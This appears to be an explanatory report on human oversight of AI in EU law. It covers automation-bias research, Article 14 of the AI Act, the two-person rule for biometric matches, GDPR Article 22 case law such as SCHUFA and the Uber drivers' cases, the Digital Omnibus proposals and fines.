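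**Explanations.** Mishra and colleagues tested whether people catch more errors when they can see how a system reached its output. They showed some participants the separate assessments behind the advice, one from the photographs of the car and one from its specifications. These participants caught fewer errors than the others (35.8% compared with 41.9%), though they followed correct advice more often (74.7% compared with 69.8%).

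The effect came entirely from cases where the two assessments agreed. Participants took agreement as confirmation, although the AI was set up to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. They did not treat disagreement as a warning. Written explanations also made people follow correct advice more often, but did not significantly change how many errors they caught.

In signal detection terms, the extra information shifted people's threshold without improving their sensitivity. The shift still made their final answers slightly more accurate, because the AI was better at the task than they were. If the AI had been worse than they were, the same shift would have reduced their accuracy.

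Citations had a similar effect on the physicians. They kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source did. These numbers are small, but the difference is large. Citations make wrong answers more convincing, though they are still useful in general because answers with a supporting source were more often correct.

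Explanations do not seem to protect people from a biased system's errors either. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found in 2023 that systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and still by about nine points when explanations were provided. An overseer probably needs evidence about the case itself. For example, a chart showing that "debt" lowered an applicant's score does not reveal that the debt belongs to someone else, but an officer can check the debt against the applicant's bank statement.

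Clinicians in one trial did not score higher when they gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, an order that might make people less inclined to adopt its errors. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups beat the 75% that clinicians scored with conventional resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first did significantly better.

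This does not settle the question for overseers, because the trial measured overall performance. The AI scored 87% on its own, so being swayed by it usually helped, but deciding first could still help in the minority of cases where the AI is wrong. The second-opinion design also had a problem. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis repeated all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3% when it had not. An overseer who wants a real second opinion should not show the AI their own view until it has answered.

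General training in AI is not enough by itself to ensure that people override wrong outputs. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Physicians who received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

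**Withholding doubtful outputs.** Another option is to hide the outputs most likely to mislead, so that people decide those cases alone. The Beijing researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis for 16 of the 200 scans would have reduced misled diagnoses by 41.7%. Total errors would have fallen by only 8.6%, since clinicians also make mistakes without AI. The researchers calculated this from existing answers and did not run a new test. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, found that withholding outputs helps when the person is better at the task than the AI, but that showing every output is preferable when the AI is better.

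Since the effects vary so much between tasks, a deployer would have to test its own overseers to know whether a measure works. A 2022 article by Ben Green criticised policies that rely on human oversight of government algorithms without evidence that people can provide it. Langer and colleagues contrast checklists, which might only confirm that a stop button exists, with experiments that measure whether overseers detect wrong outputs and override them accurately. They warn that such experiments are expensive and their results may not carry over to other settings.

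A bank could run a small version of this test by mixing old applications with known outcomes into an officer's queue, some with correct scores and some with wrong ones. It would need both kinds to measure *h* and *f*. If only 5% of the test scores were wrong, the officer would have to review 1,000 of them to see 50 errors. A higher share of wrong scores would make the test shorter, but an officer who notices the extra errors may become more suspicious than usual, and the bank would then overestimate how many errors its staff catch on an ordinary day.

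## What does the Act do about automation bias?

Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. This applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions, such as a credit-scoring tool. The provision does not expressly require anyone to reduce or measure the bias. On a literal reading, a provider could comply even if a loan officer who knows about automation bias still approves every wrong score.

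Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, although overseers are prone to others, including algorithm aversion. The legislative history does not explain the choice. The reference was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal, and a European Parliament opinion cited experiments in which people relied on AI more than its designers had intended. The final recitals do not mention this research.

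### The provider's duty and the deployer's workplace

The Act places this duty on the provider, although the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. Laux and Ruschemeier list causes that psychologists have identified, including tiredness, poor training, heavy workloads, complex tasks, badly presented information and a lack of accountability for the outcome. The provider of a credit-scoring tool controls the screen and the instructions, but the bank controls most of the other causes, such as how many files an officer has to review in a morning. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* likewise calls work design "an overlooked but critical dimension of AI oversight" (2025).

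Laux and Ruschemeier would close this gap by reading Article 14 together with the deployer's duty in Article 26(2) to choose trained and supported overseers. They argue that if automation bias is important enough to name in the Act, "necessary" training and support should include whatever the deployer can do to make overseers aware of it. The bank would then have to cover automation bias in its training even if the provider's instructions hardly mention it.

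The gap is also somewhat narrower than their analysis suggests, because a provider can set a limit in the instructions for use on how many files each officer reviews. But it has little commercial reason to do so, because a tool that needs more staff is harder to sell.

Some systems are exempt from the duty because they do not count as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), this can include a tool that flags exam marks out of line with a teacher's usual pattern, if it is not meant to replace or influence the teacher's assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people may over-rely even on a tool that is only meant to support them. A teacher might lower a correct mark just because the software flagged it. The EDPS (2025) lists the idea that automation does not influence human judgment among mistaken assumptions about oversight.

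Article 14(4)(b) does not apply to such a tool because it is not high-risk. The provider makes the initial assessment itself, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to address automation bias in that assessment before they can claim the exemption.

### Is a warning notice enough?

A provider could try to comply by warning officers on the login screen not to rely too much on the score. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty this way. They argue that a notice is not enough, because Article 14(1) requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and that word has no meaning if nobody checks whether a measure makes overseers aware of the bias. If awareness turns out not to be enough, they would require proportionate measures, based on current research, that counteract the bias.

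According to its opening words, the list in Article 14(4) serves to implement the article's previous paragraphs, so awareness of automation bias is a means to effective oversight. The word "remain" also suggests that this awareness has to last, and an officer who read a notice on their first day may have forgotten it by the five-hundredth application.

The Act's wording also supports an argument against them. Lawmakers could have written "avoid" or "reduce" but chose "remain aware", and they qualified the whole list with "as appropriate and proportionate". A court might therefore require measures that actually make overseers aware, without holding the provider responsible if aware overseers still follow wrong advice. On that reading, a notice that everyone clicks away would fail, but a reminder that officers understood could pass even if it changed none of their decisions.

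This difference matters because awareness may not change behaviour much. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants followed a biased AI as readily as a fair one, despite a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, offers a possible explanation. In this framework, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and how well the available interventions work. Awareness of automation bias might make an overseer look harder, but they could still lack the information needed to detect an error, such as a missing bank statement.

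Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Laux and Ruschemeier. Some authors, however, are more pessimistic about what the Act can achieve. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites the knee-scan experiment as an example of a failure that Article 14(4)(b) "anticipates and cannot prevent". The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion, because it did not compare different ways of making clinicians aware of the bias.

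Oversight can be effective without constant attention if the system gives the overseer a good reason to look and enough time to act. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* describes an overseer as someone who can intervene without taking part in every decision. The draft standard on human oversight has clauses on retrospective review and on interventions triggered by alerts, as well as continuous monitoring. An article on autonomous vehicles from Lisbon Public Law reads the Act more strictly. It objects that "effectively overseen" essentially means "constantly supervised", a requirement people could not meet if that reading is right, and one that ignores decades of research on how people become complacent about automation.

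A stricter duty could also make overseers too suspicious. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may have an incentive to encourage this, for example by displaying doubts about the reliability of every output. This would reduce the provider's legal risk, while wrongful overrides would harm the bank and its applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this harm to keep humans in control of decisions.

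However, other parts of Article 14(4) limit this strategy. Under points (a) and (c), the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities as well as its limitations, and to interpret its output correctly. A provider that made an accurate tool look unreliable would arguably breach both.

### How could anyone prove automation bias?

A provider that fails to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias can face a substantial fine. An authority would first have to prove the failure, which may be hard because awareness is a mental state. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that if providers and deployers must make overseers aware in practice, the occurrence of automation bias could itself be evidence that they did not.

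A single decision rarely proves that automation bias occurred. Suppose a loan officer approves an AI system's mistaken refusal of a loan. The officer may have trusted the system's score too much, but may also have misread the file or independently reached the same wrong conclusion. An investigator needs many decisions, preferably from an experiment, to tell these explanations apart. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting the bank's oversight process afterwards would usually cost too much and take too long.

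A standard psychological test might be cheaper, but none is available for this purpose. Laux and Ruschemeier draw a comparison with the Implicit Association Test, which is meant to reveal unconscious biases. Its value as evidence is limited because psychologists still dispute how well its results predict behaviour.

They therefore consider expert testimony about the conditions of oversight the most likely form of proof. A behavioural psychologist could examine what the bank told its officers about automation bias, how the screen presented the scores and how long each decision took. If time stamps showed that an officer had approved 300 refusals in an hour, an average of 12 seconds each, that would be strong evidence that the officer was not assessing the applications, though it would not prove that automation bias caused any particular refusal.

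The method works less well in ordinary cases. If officers had five minutes per file and reasonable training, two experts could easily disagree about whether those conditions were good enough. The evidence may also be missing, since the Act does not expressly require most systems to log what the overseer did.

If experts disagree in a case before the Court of Justice, their backgrounds may matter. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Court relies heavily on what the parties submit. In past cases involving scientific uncertainty, it has considered the experts' credentials, their fields and whether they worked for public or private institutions. The Court might therefore give more weight to a study by independent researchers than to one by the provider's own staff.

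### When the right answer is itself in dispute

To show that an overseer wrongly followed a system, someone has to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate the difficulty with a hiring example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker.

The provider of a tool that selects candidates for interview adopts a fairness threshold. The selection rate for each minority group must be at least 80% of the rate for the group that does best. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men. The rates are 0.30 and 0.40, and

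0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

This is below the threshold, so the result is unfair by the provider's measure. The recruiter who oversees the tool may still consider it fair and leave the list as it is. An outside observer could not tell from the figures whether this was automation bias or a considered judgment.

The recruiter has a good argument in this case. With seven interview places and ten applicants of each sex, a four-to-three split is as even as possible, yet it fails the 80% test whichever group gets the fourth place. If the tool had selected 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the ratio would be the same, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that the US anti-discrimination guidance containing the 80% rule also emphasises the need for further statistical analysis.

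The provider's threshold does not bind the recruiter either. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the recruiter must apply EU non-discrimination law to protect the candidates' fundamental rights, and that this law has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. The provider, the recruiter and a court could therefore reach different conclusions about the same list.

This objection is strongest for questions of fairness. Other errors concern facts that anyone can check, such as whether a debt belongs to the applicant or whether a CV contains a qualification. An authority that wanted to prove automation bias would do better to start with these errors.

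### Testing overseers with deliberate errors

Laux and Ruschemeier would like the harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with new findings. Laux and Ruschemeier describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but because of the cost, they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will require it for every high-risk system. A cheaper option would be a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

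Langer and colleagues show how little a checklist might establish. One of their sample items is that the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs". An auditor could tick this after seeing a single training slide. More detailed items could cover the skills an overseer needs or the maximum length of a shift, but such a list has no obvious point of completion. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible.

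Punzi and colleagues have developed a more thorough toolkit for recruitment systems. They worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into questions for providers. The toolkit has yet to be tested empirically, so it is not known whether overseers catch more errors when providers use it.

Langer and colleagues propose combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. If every officer has attended the training and the stop button works, the system passes the checklist, and nobody runs the experiment that would show how many wrong scores the officers approve. It would be safer to choose which systems to test based on the harm a missed error could cause.

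AESIA describes a test in section 4.2.4 of its oversight guide. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that deliberately makes the system produce some wrong outputs. The deployer uses it before the system goes live, and later as a training exercise, to see whether overseers notice the errors. The mode must work only in a test environment with realistic data, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one.

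In AESIA's insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose to a doctor based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to recognise the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. In its aid-granting example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to correct it.

These tests go well beyond a notice because they measure what overseers do. They also require the overseer to find the right answer, so a doctor who rejected every dose but could not give the correct one would fail. But AESIA does not set a pass mark and leaves several design questions to whoever runs the test.

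A forced-error test needs a comparison group that does not see the tool's output, so that automation bias can be separated from ordinary mistakes. Suppose loan officers approve 40% of the wrong scores in a test. If other officers assess the same applications without a score and get 15% wrong, the tool's influence probably accounts for about 25 percentage points. If the second group also gets 40% wrong, the applications are difficult, and better information would help more than a warning about automation bias.

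The test also has to include enough errors. If an officer catches 16 of 20, the observed rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. A bank can get a more precise figure by combining the results of many officers, although this could hide one officer who misses nearly everything.

The planted errors should resemble those the system makes. Almost any official would question a large grant to a wealthy family. A grant that is slightly too low because the system overlooked one child is harder to spot, and may be much more common.

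The draft standard could make testing of this kind a normal part of compliance. According to DIN's table of contents, clause 5.5.1 covers awareness of automation bias and clause 5.5.2 covers testing for it. The separate clause on testing suggests that the drafters don't consider a warning sufficient. However, both clauses and the next topic start on page 21, so the two clauses together take up less than a page. That leaves little room for a detailed method with sample sizes, comparison groups and pass marks.

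The table of contents does not show who must run the tests, though the standard is mainly for providers. A provider can test its interface on volunteers, but only the bank can test its own officers under their usual workload. Other clauses, on overload and on measures that the deployer implements, may partly address this problem.

Draft international guidance on human oversight of AI systems, ISO/IEC 42105, may also help. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists the draft with a comment period that ended on 16 February 2026. Because it is international guidance, it would not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

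Until the requirements apply, a deployer can use its purchase contract to ask for evidence that human oversight is real. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that this question can be settled only in contracts before late 2027. A bank could, for instance, make part of the price depend on the results of a forced-error test.

### Two people for every biometric match

The Act does not rely on awareness for remote biometric identification systems, which Article 14(5) covers. *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks* (2024) uses the Act's own definition of these systems: they identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. A camera that compares everyone entering a stadium with a list of banned fans would qualify, but a phone that unlocks when it recognises its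 owner would not.

At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm each match. If a stadium's system matches a visitor to a banned fan, one guard's agreement is not enough to turn the visitor away. This rule can work even if neither guard has heard of automation bias, because it changes the procedure rather than how the guards think.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether they make a separate judgment. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, would wrongly confirm 20% of a system's false matches. If the two judge independently, both will confirm 4% of the false matches (0.20 × 0.20), but if the second copies the first, the share stays at 20%.

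| Second reviewer | False matches confirmed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Judges every match independently | 40 |
| Copies the first reviewer half the time | 120 |
| Always copies the first reviewer | 200 |

If the second guard copies a colleague's decision half the time, half of the benefit is lost. This could happen without bad intent, for example if the screen shows that the colleague has already confirmed the match. The second guard might then over-rely on the colleague the way people over-rely on a machine.

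The Act requires the two reviewers to act "separately" but does not specify whether the second may see the first one's answer. Hiding the answer would serve the purpose of the rule better. But Recital 73 allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, and suggests that automatically logging the separate verifications could be enough. Such logs would not show that both people looked carefully.

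The draft standard devotes more space to this rule than to automation bias in general. Clause 5.8, which runs from page 24 to page 26, covers technical means of preventing the use of unreviewed matches, the review process and interface, documentation, and the reviewers' competence. Clause 5.8.3 is titled "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms", so the drafters have evidently recognised the problem of copying. The title does not show whether they require the system to hide the first answer.

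Even reviewers who never communicate can make the same mistakes, because some pairs of faces are harder to tell apart than others. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of the easy false matches and 35% of the hard ones, and the 1,000 false matches are split equally between the two kinds. The average is still 20%. But two reviewers will together confirm about one easy match and 61 hard ones, which makes about 6% instead of 4%. In general, if *p* is the chance that a reviewer wrongly confirms a particular match, and it is the same for both reviewers, the share that both confirm is

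(average of *p*)² + variance of *p*

A second reviewer helps less when the matches vary more in difficulty. The 4% figure is therefore close to a best case, unless the two reviewers tend to notice different things.

Recent evidence suggests that difficulty varies in this way. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, tested 801 people untrained in face comparison. Each judged 12 pairs of faces, nine of which showed two different people whom one of four commercial algorithms could mistake for each other. The researchers grouped these false matches by how strict a security setting they would pass, from those that wrongly match one pair in 1,000 to those that wrongly match one in a million.

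People detected some of the false matches at every setting, but fewer at the stricter ones. A stricter setting filters out the pairs that look least alike, so the remaining errors are also harder for people to spot. Detection also varied between the four algorithms, even though their accuracy was comparable. A deployer could therefore choose an algorithm partly for how easily reviewers can spot its mistakes.

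The experiment does not show how well the two-person rule would work in practice. Edakoth and colleagues chose the most difficult pairs at each level, and Article 14(5) requires trained reviewers. But their participants did not know what the algorithm had decided, and a guard who knows the system has reported a match may be more inclined to see one.

A stricter setting can still reduce the total number of wrongly confirmed matches, so the results don't mean that deployers should choose a looser one. If the stricter setting produces a tenth as many false matches, and two reviewers would confirm 4% of them at the looser setting, they would have to confirm more than 40% at the stricter one before the total increased. But the review gives less protection to each person the system still wrongly identifies.

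A second reviewer also makes the system miss more people it was meant to find. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches and both have to confirm, 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of correct matches are confirmed, compared with 90% for a single reviewer. For a stadium, this may mean a few more banned fans get in. If the police are looking for a kidnapped child, missing a correct match could be much worse than checking a false one.

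This trade-off may be one reason Article 14(5) exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the two-person rule disproportionate. Without such a law, the rule applies to a police force just as it does to a stadium operator, even if the force is short of staff.

Still, the exemption covers the uses in which a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The Act does not require a substitute, such as a second check after urgent action has begun, although its general oversight requirements continue to apply. A country that uses the exemption could limit it to urgent cases. A search for a kidnapped child could then go ahead after one confirmation, while a routine search of old footage would need two.

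## When does human review keep a decision from being automated?

If loan officers never override a credit-scoring tool, the bank may be breaking data protection law as well as overseeing the tool badly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 has applied since May 2018, so companies must comply with it even before Article 14 of the AI Act takes effect.

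### What Article 22 restricts

AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban with exceptions. A company may make a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

The Court of Justice treats Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. People therefore don't have to object first, even though the article is worded as a "right not to be subject" to such decisions. A bank that automatically refuses loans when no exception applies breaks the law even if no applicant complains.

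Human review before a decision can take the case outside Article 22 altogether. If it doesn't, and the company relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires the company to let the affected person obtain human intervention afterwards, express their point of view and contest the decision.

A company might try to escape the article by having an employee sign off on every output. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the system's results without actually influencing them, the decision is still solely automated. Article 26 of the AI Act requires competence and authority too, but the guidelines also cover how the reviewer uses them.

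The hiring tool that shows a recruiter 20 of 500 applicants is clearly making automated decisions, because the software alone excludes the other 480. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision, so these exclusions probably need to fall under one of the GDPR's exceptions. The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may have to sift them automatically before it can offer anyone a contract, but that argument is much weaker for 500 applications.

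### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case on human involvement concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), in Case C-634/21, arose after a lender refused credit to a person identified as OQ. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score and to erase data that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions.

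Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ challenged that refusal in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, which met the second condition. On the third, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding, quoted by the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023), that an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to the refusal of the loan.

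The Court was also concerned that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's warning that people could then circumvent Article 22. SCHUFA could avoid the article because it doesn't refuse anyone a loan, and the bank could avoid it because a clerk signs the refusal.

The applicant would then struggle to get an explanation from either SCHUFA or the bank, according to Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*. SCHUFA would not have to explain an automated decision it had not made. Even if the bank's refusal did count as automated, the bank would generally not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

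The Court therefore ruled that calculating a person's score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with that person. The Court sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided an exception, according to the law firm Michalsons.

### A clerk who may depart from the score

The judgment does not specify how much a lender must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. But a clerk's freedom to ignore the score cannot be enough by itself to keep the score outside Article 22, because the court based its ruling on how lenders actually behaved.

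Laux and Ruschemeier conclude more broadly that a decision can be automated even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise, as long as the score is decisive for the outcome. On this view, a bank and its provider could comply with Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) of the AI Act, and the bank could still be making automated decisions, even with officers who understand automation bias. In 2021, the EU's data protection authorities were more optimistic, suggesting that qualified human oversight could ensure compliance with Article 22 of the GDPR.

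Laux and Ruschemeier's conclusion is well founded for scores from an outside agency. It is less certain for a tool that the bank runs itself, because the Court was partly trying to close a gap that arises when one company produces the score and another issues the refusal. A bank that does both cannot pass responsibility to anyone else. Still, the score affects the applicant in the same way whoever calculates it, and the 2018 guidelines would cover officers who merely apply the bank's own scores.

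A bank's overall override rate can be misleading evidence that its officers think for themselves, because the Court looked at what happened to people with insufficient scores. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, of which 1,000 get a low score, and its officers change 400 results, or 4% of the total. If 380 of those changes are refusals of applicants with good scores, only 20 people with low scores get a loan. The other 980, or 98% of those with low scores, are refused, which looks very much like "almost all cases".

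Officers can often agree with a score without relying on it heavily, so a low override rate doesn't prove automation bias. If they would have refused 95% of the low-scoring applicants without seeing the score, it may have had little influence.

The bank has good reason to test this, because the GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from the outside that a human really made a decision. A credit agency has an even harder problem, because its own compliance depends on how officers at other companies use its scores. It can make banks promise not to rely too heavily on the scores, but that will not help much if the officers do so anyway.

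### Symbolic review at Uber

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's human reviewers more directly in April 2023. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. The drivers argued that Uber had done so without meaningful human intervention, but a lower court had accepted in 2021 that its staff were sufficiently involved.

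The appeal court disagreed for three of the four drivers, finding on the evidence before it that the reviewers' involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

Hearing from the driver matters because a reviewer otherwise sees mostly what the system has selected. If software flags a series of unusually long trips as fraud, the record of those trips will seem to confirm it. The driver may be able to explain that a bridge was closed. Without that information, even a reviewer with full authority to lift the suspension would have little reason to do so.

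In related cases, six Uber drivers and a group of drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, asked for their personal data and information about the systems used to manage them. The Uber drivers wanted to know how these systems affected matching, pricing and ratings. The court ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. Drivers need this information to challenge a decision because the company holds nearly all the evidence of how it was made.

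The Platform Work Directive now goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR for this kind of work. Its Article 10 requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, with no exception for contracts or consent. Most member states missed the deadline for putting the Directive into national law, so many drivers still have to rely on the GDPR.

### The right to an explanation

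The AI Act's oversight rules and the GDPR give rights and abilities to different people:

| Rule | Who benefits | What they get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) | The overseer | The ability to disregard, override or reverse an output | Gives the affected person no claim |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The affected person | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Covers only automated decisions that rest on a contract or consent |
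| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The affected person | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Mainly concerns decisions under Article 22 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Includes no right to a review |

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice clarified the GDPR's right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract for insufficient credit, based on an automated assessment. The customer wanted to know how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, had reached that result.

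The Court held that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests.

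A tool might confuse a loan applicant with a heavily indebted person of the same name. A list of 200 weighted variables would be of little use to the applicant. But if the bank explains that the score was 480, that the limit is 550, and that the score would have been 610 without a debt of €20,000, the applicant can reply that they never had such a debt. The Court linked the two rights because people need to understand an automated decision before they can effectively contest it.

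Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of the gap left when a human takes part in the decision. It covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if they are not solely automated. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must give them a clear and meaningful explanation.

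The right covers most Annex III systems, such as those for hiring and credit, but not critical infrastructure. It does not cover Annex I products, so a patient could not use it to find out why an insulin pump gave a certain dose. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Because it covers only high-risk systems, it will probably be of little use before the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027.

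An explanation under Article 86 could also help someone bring a claim under Article 22. If a bank has to describe the tool's role truthfully, it may have to admit that its officers refuse nearly everyone below a certain score. The applicant could then argue that the decision was effectively automated.

### Can someone demand that an overseer reconsider?

Articles 14 and 86 of the AI Act do not let a loan applicant require the overseer to use the override. The applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority that the oversight is inadequate, but the authority does not decide whether the applicant should get the loan.

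Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets the applicant demand human intervention from the company, but not choose the reviewer or insist on a different result. For the review to be meaningful, the reviewer needs the power to change the decision and has to consider what the applicant says, rather than simply rerun the score.

The claim also has the odd consequence that an applicant refused automatically under the contract exception can demand that a person look at the case, but an applicant refused by an officer after a genuine but mistaken review cannot, at least under Article 22, because a person has already looked. The second applicant can still ask the bank to correct inaccurate data under Article 16 of the GDPR, which would help if a debt was recorded by mistake but not if the officer used poor judgment.

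The EU has largely removed this oddity for consumer loans. Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if an officer makes the decision. The consumer can ask the lender for an explanation, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Member states were due to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. Platform workers have a similar right to request a review under Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

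No comparable EU rule covers every high-risk system. If a recruiter rejects a job applicant after reading a misleading score, the applicant has no general right to have the recruiter reconsider. A national law that lets a public authority decide automatically about family aid must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 of the GDPR does not expressly require human intervention to be one of them. A family would often have to use the ordinary appeal procedure.

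### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending Article 22 in the part of the Digital Omnibus that deals with data. That part is not yet law, unlike the part on AI.

The Commission wanted to restate the article as a list of conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' governments were also reluctant, and an early compromise text in the Council appeared to drop the change. EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

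A narrower version returned in April as a compromise, described in the Council of the EU's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The compromise keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use, because an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Council's draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), takes the same approach and keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

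The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, does not mention Article 22, so the May draft is the clearest guide to what the governments want. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and only then can the two institutions negotiate a final text.

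Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute tested the Commission's proposal by applying it to past cases, including those against Uber. Turki reports that they concluded Uber would have been in a stronger position, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. They also warn that companies could refuse requests for data if workers wanted it as evidence in an employment dispute. The Council's May draft reduces this risk, since a company would have to show that the request was abusive.

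Neither version changes the meaning of "solely", so a decision would still fall under Article 22 if its reviewers approve everything. But a company could more easily admit that its decisions are automated and rely on the contract exception. For instance, the employer with 500 job applications could no longer be denied the exception just because a recruiter had time to read them.

A bank would then have less reason under the GDPR to pay for a real review of every refusal, and could wait until an applicant asked for one, which many applicants with a good case would never do. Article 14 of the AI Act would still require the provider of a high-risk tool to let an officer change the result.

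## Who is liable when an overseer acts or fails to act?

When a high-risk AI system harms someone, an authority may be able to fine its provider or deployer under the AI Act, but the injured person receives none of that money. The Act also gives them no claim to compensation, so they have to sue under other laws, which treat a physical injury very differently from a lost job or loan.

### Fines under the AI Act

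Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its duties, such as the duty to build a high-risk system that complies with Article 14, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to a deployer that breaches Article 26, for example by assigning oversight to someone without training. *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces Article 99 with the 2026 amendments.

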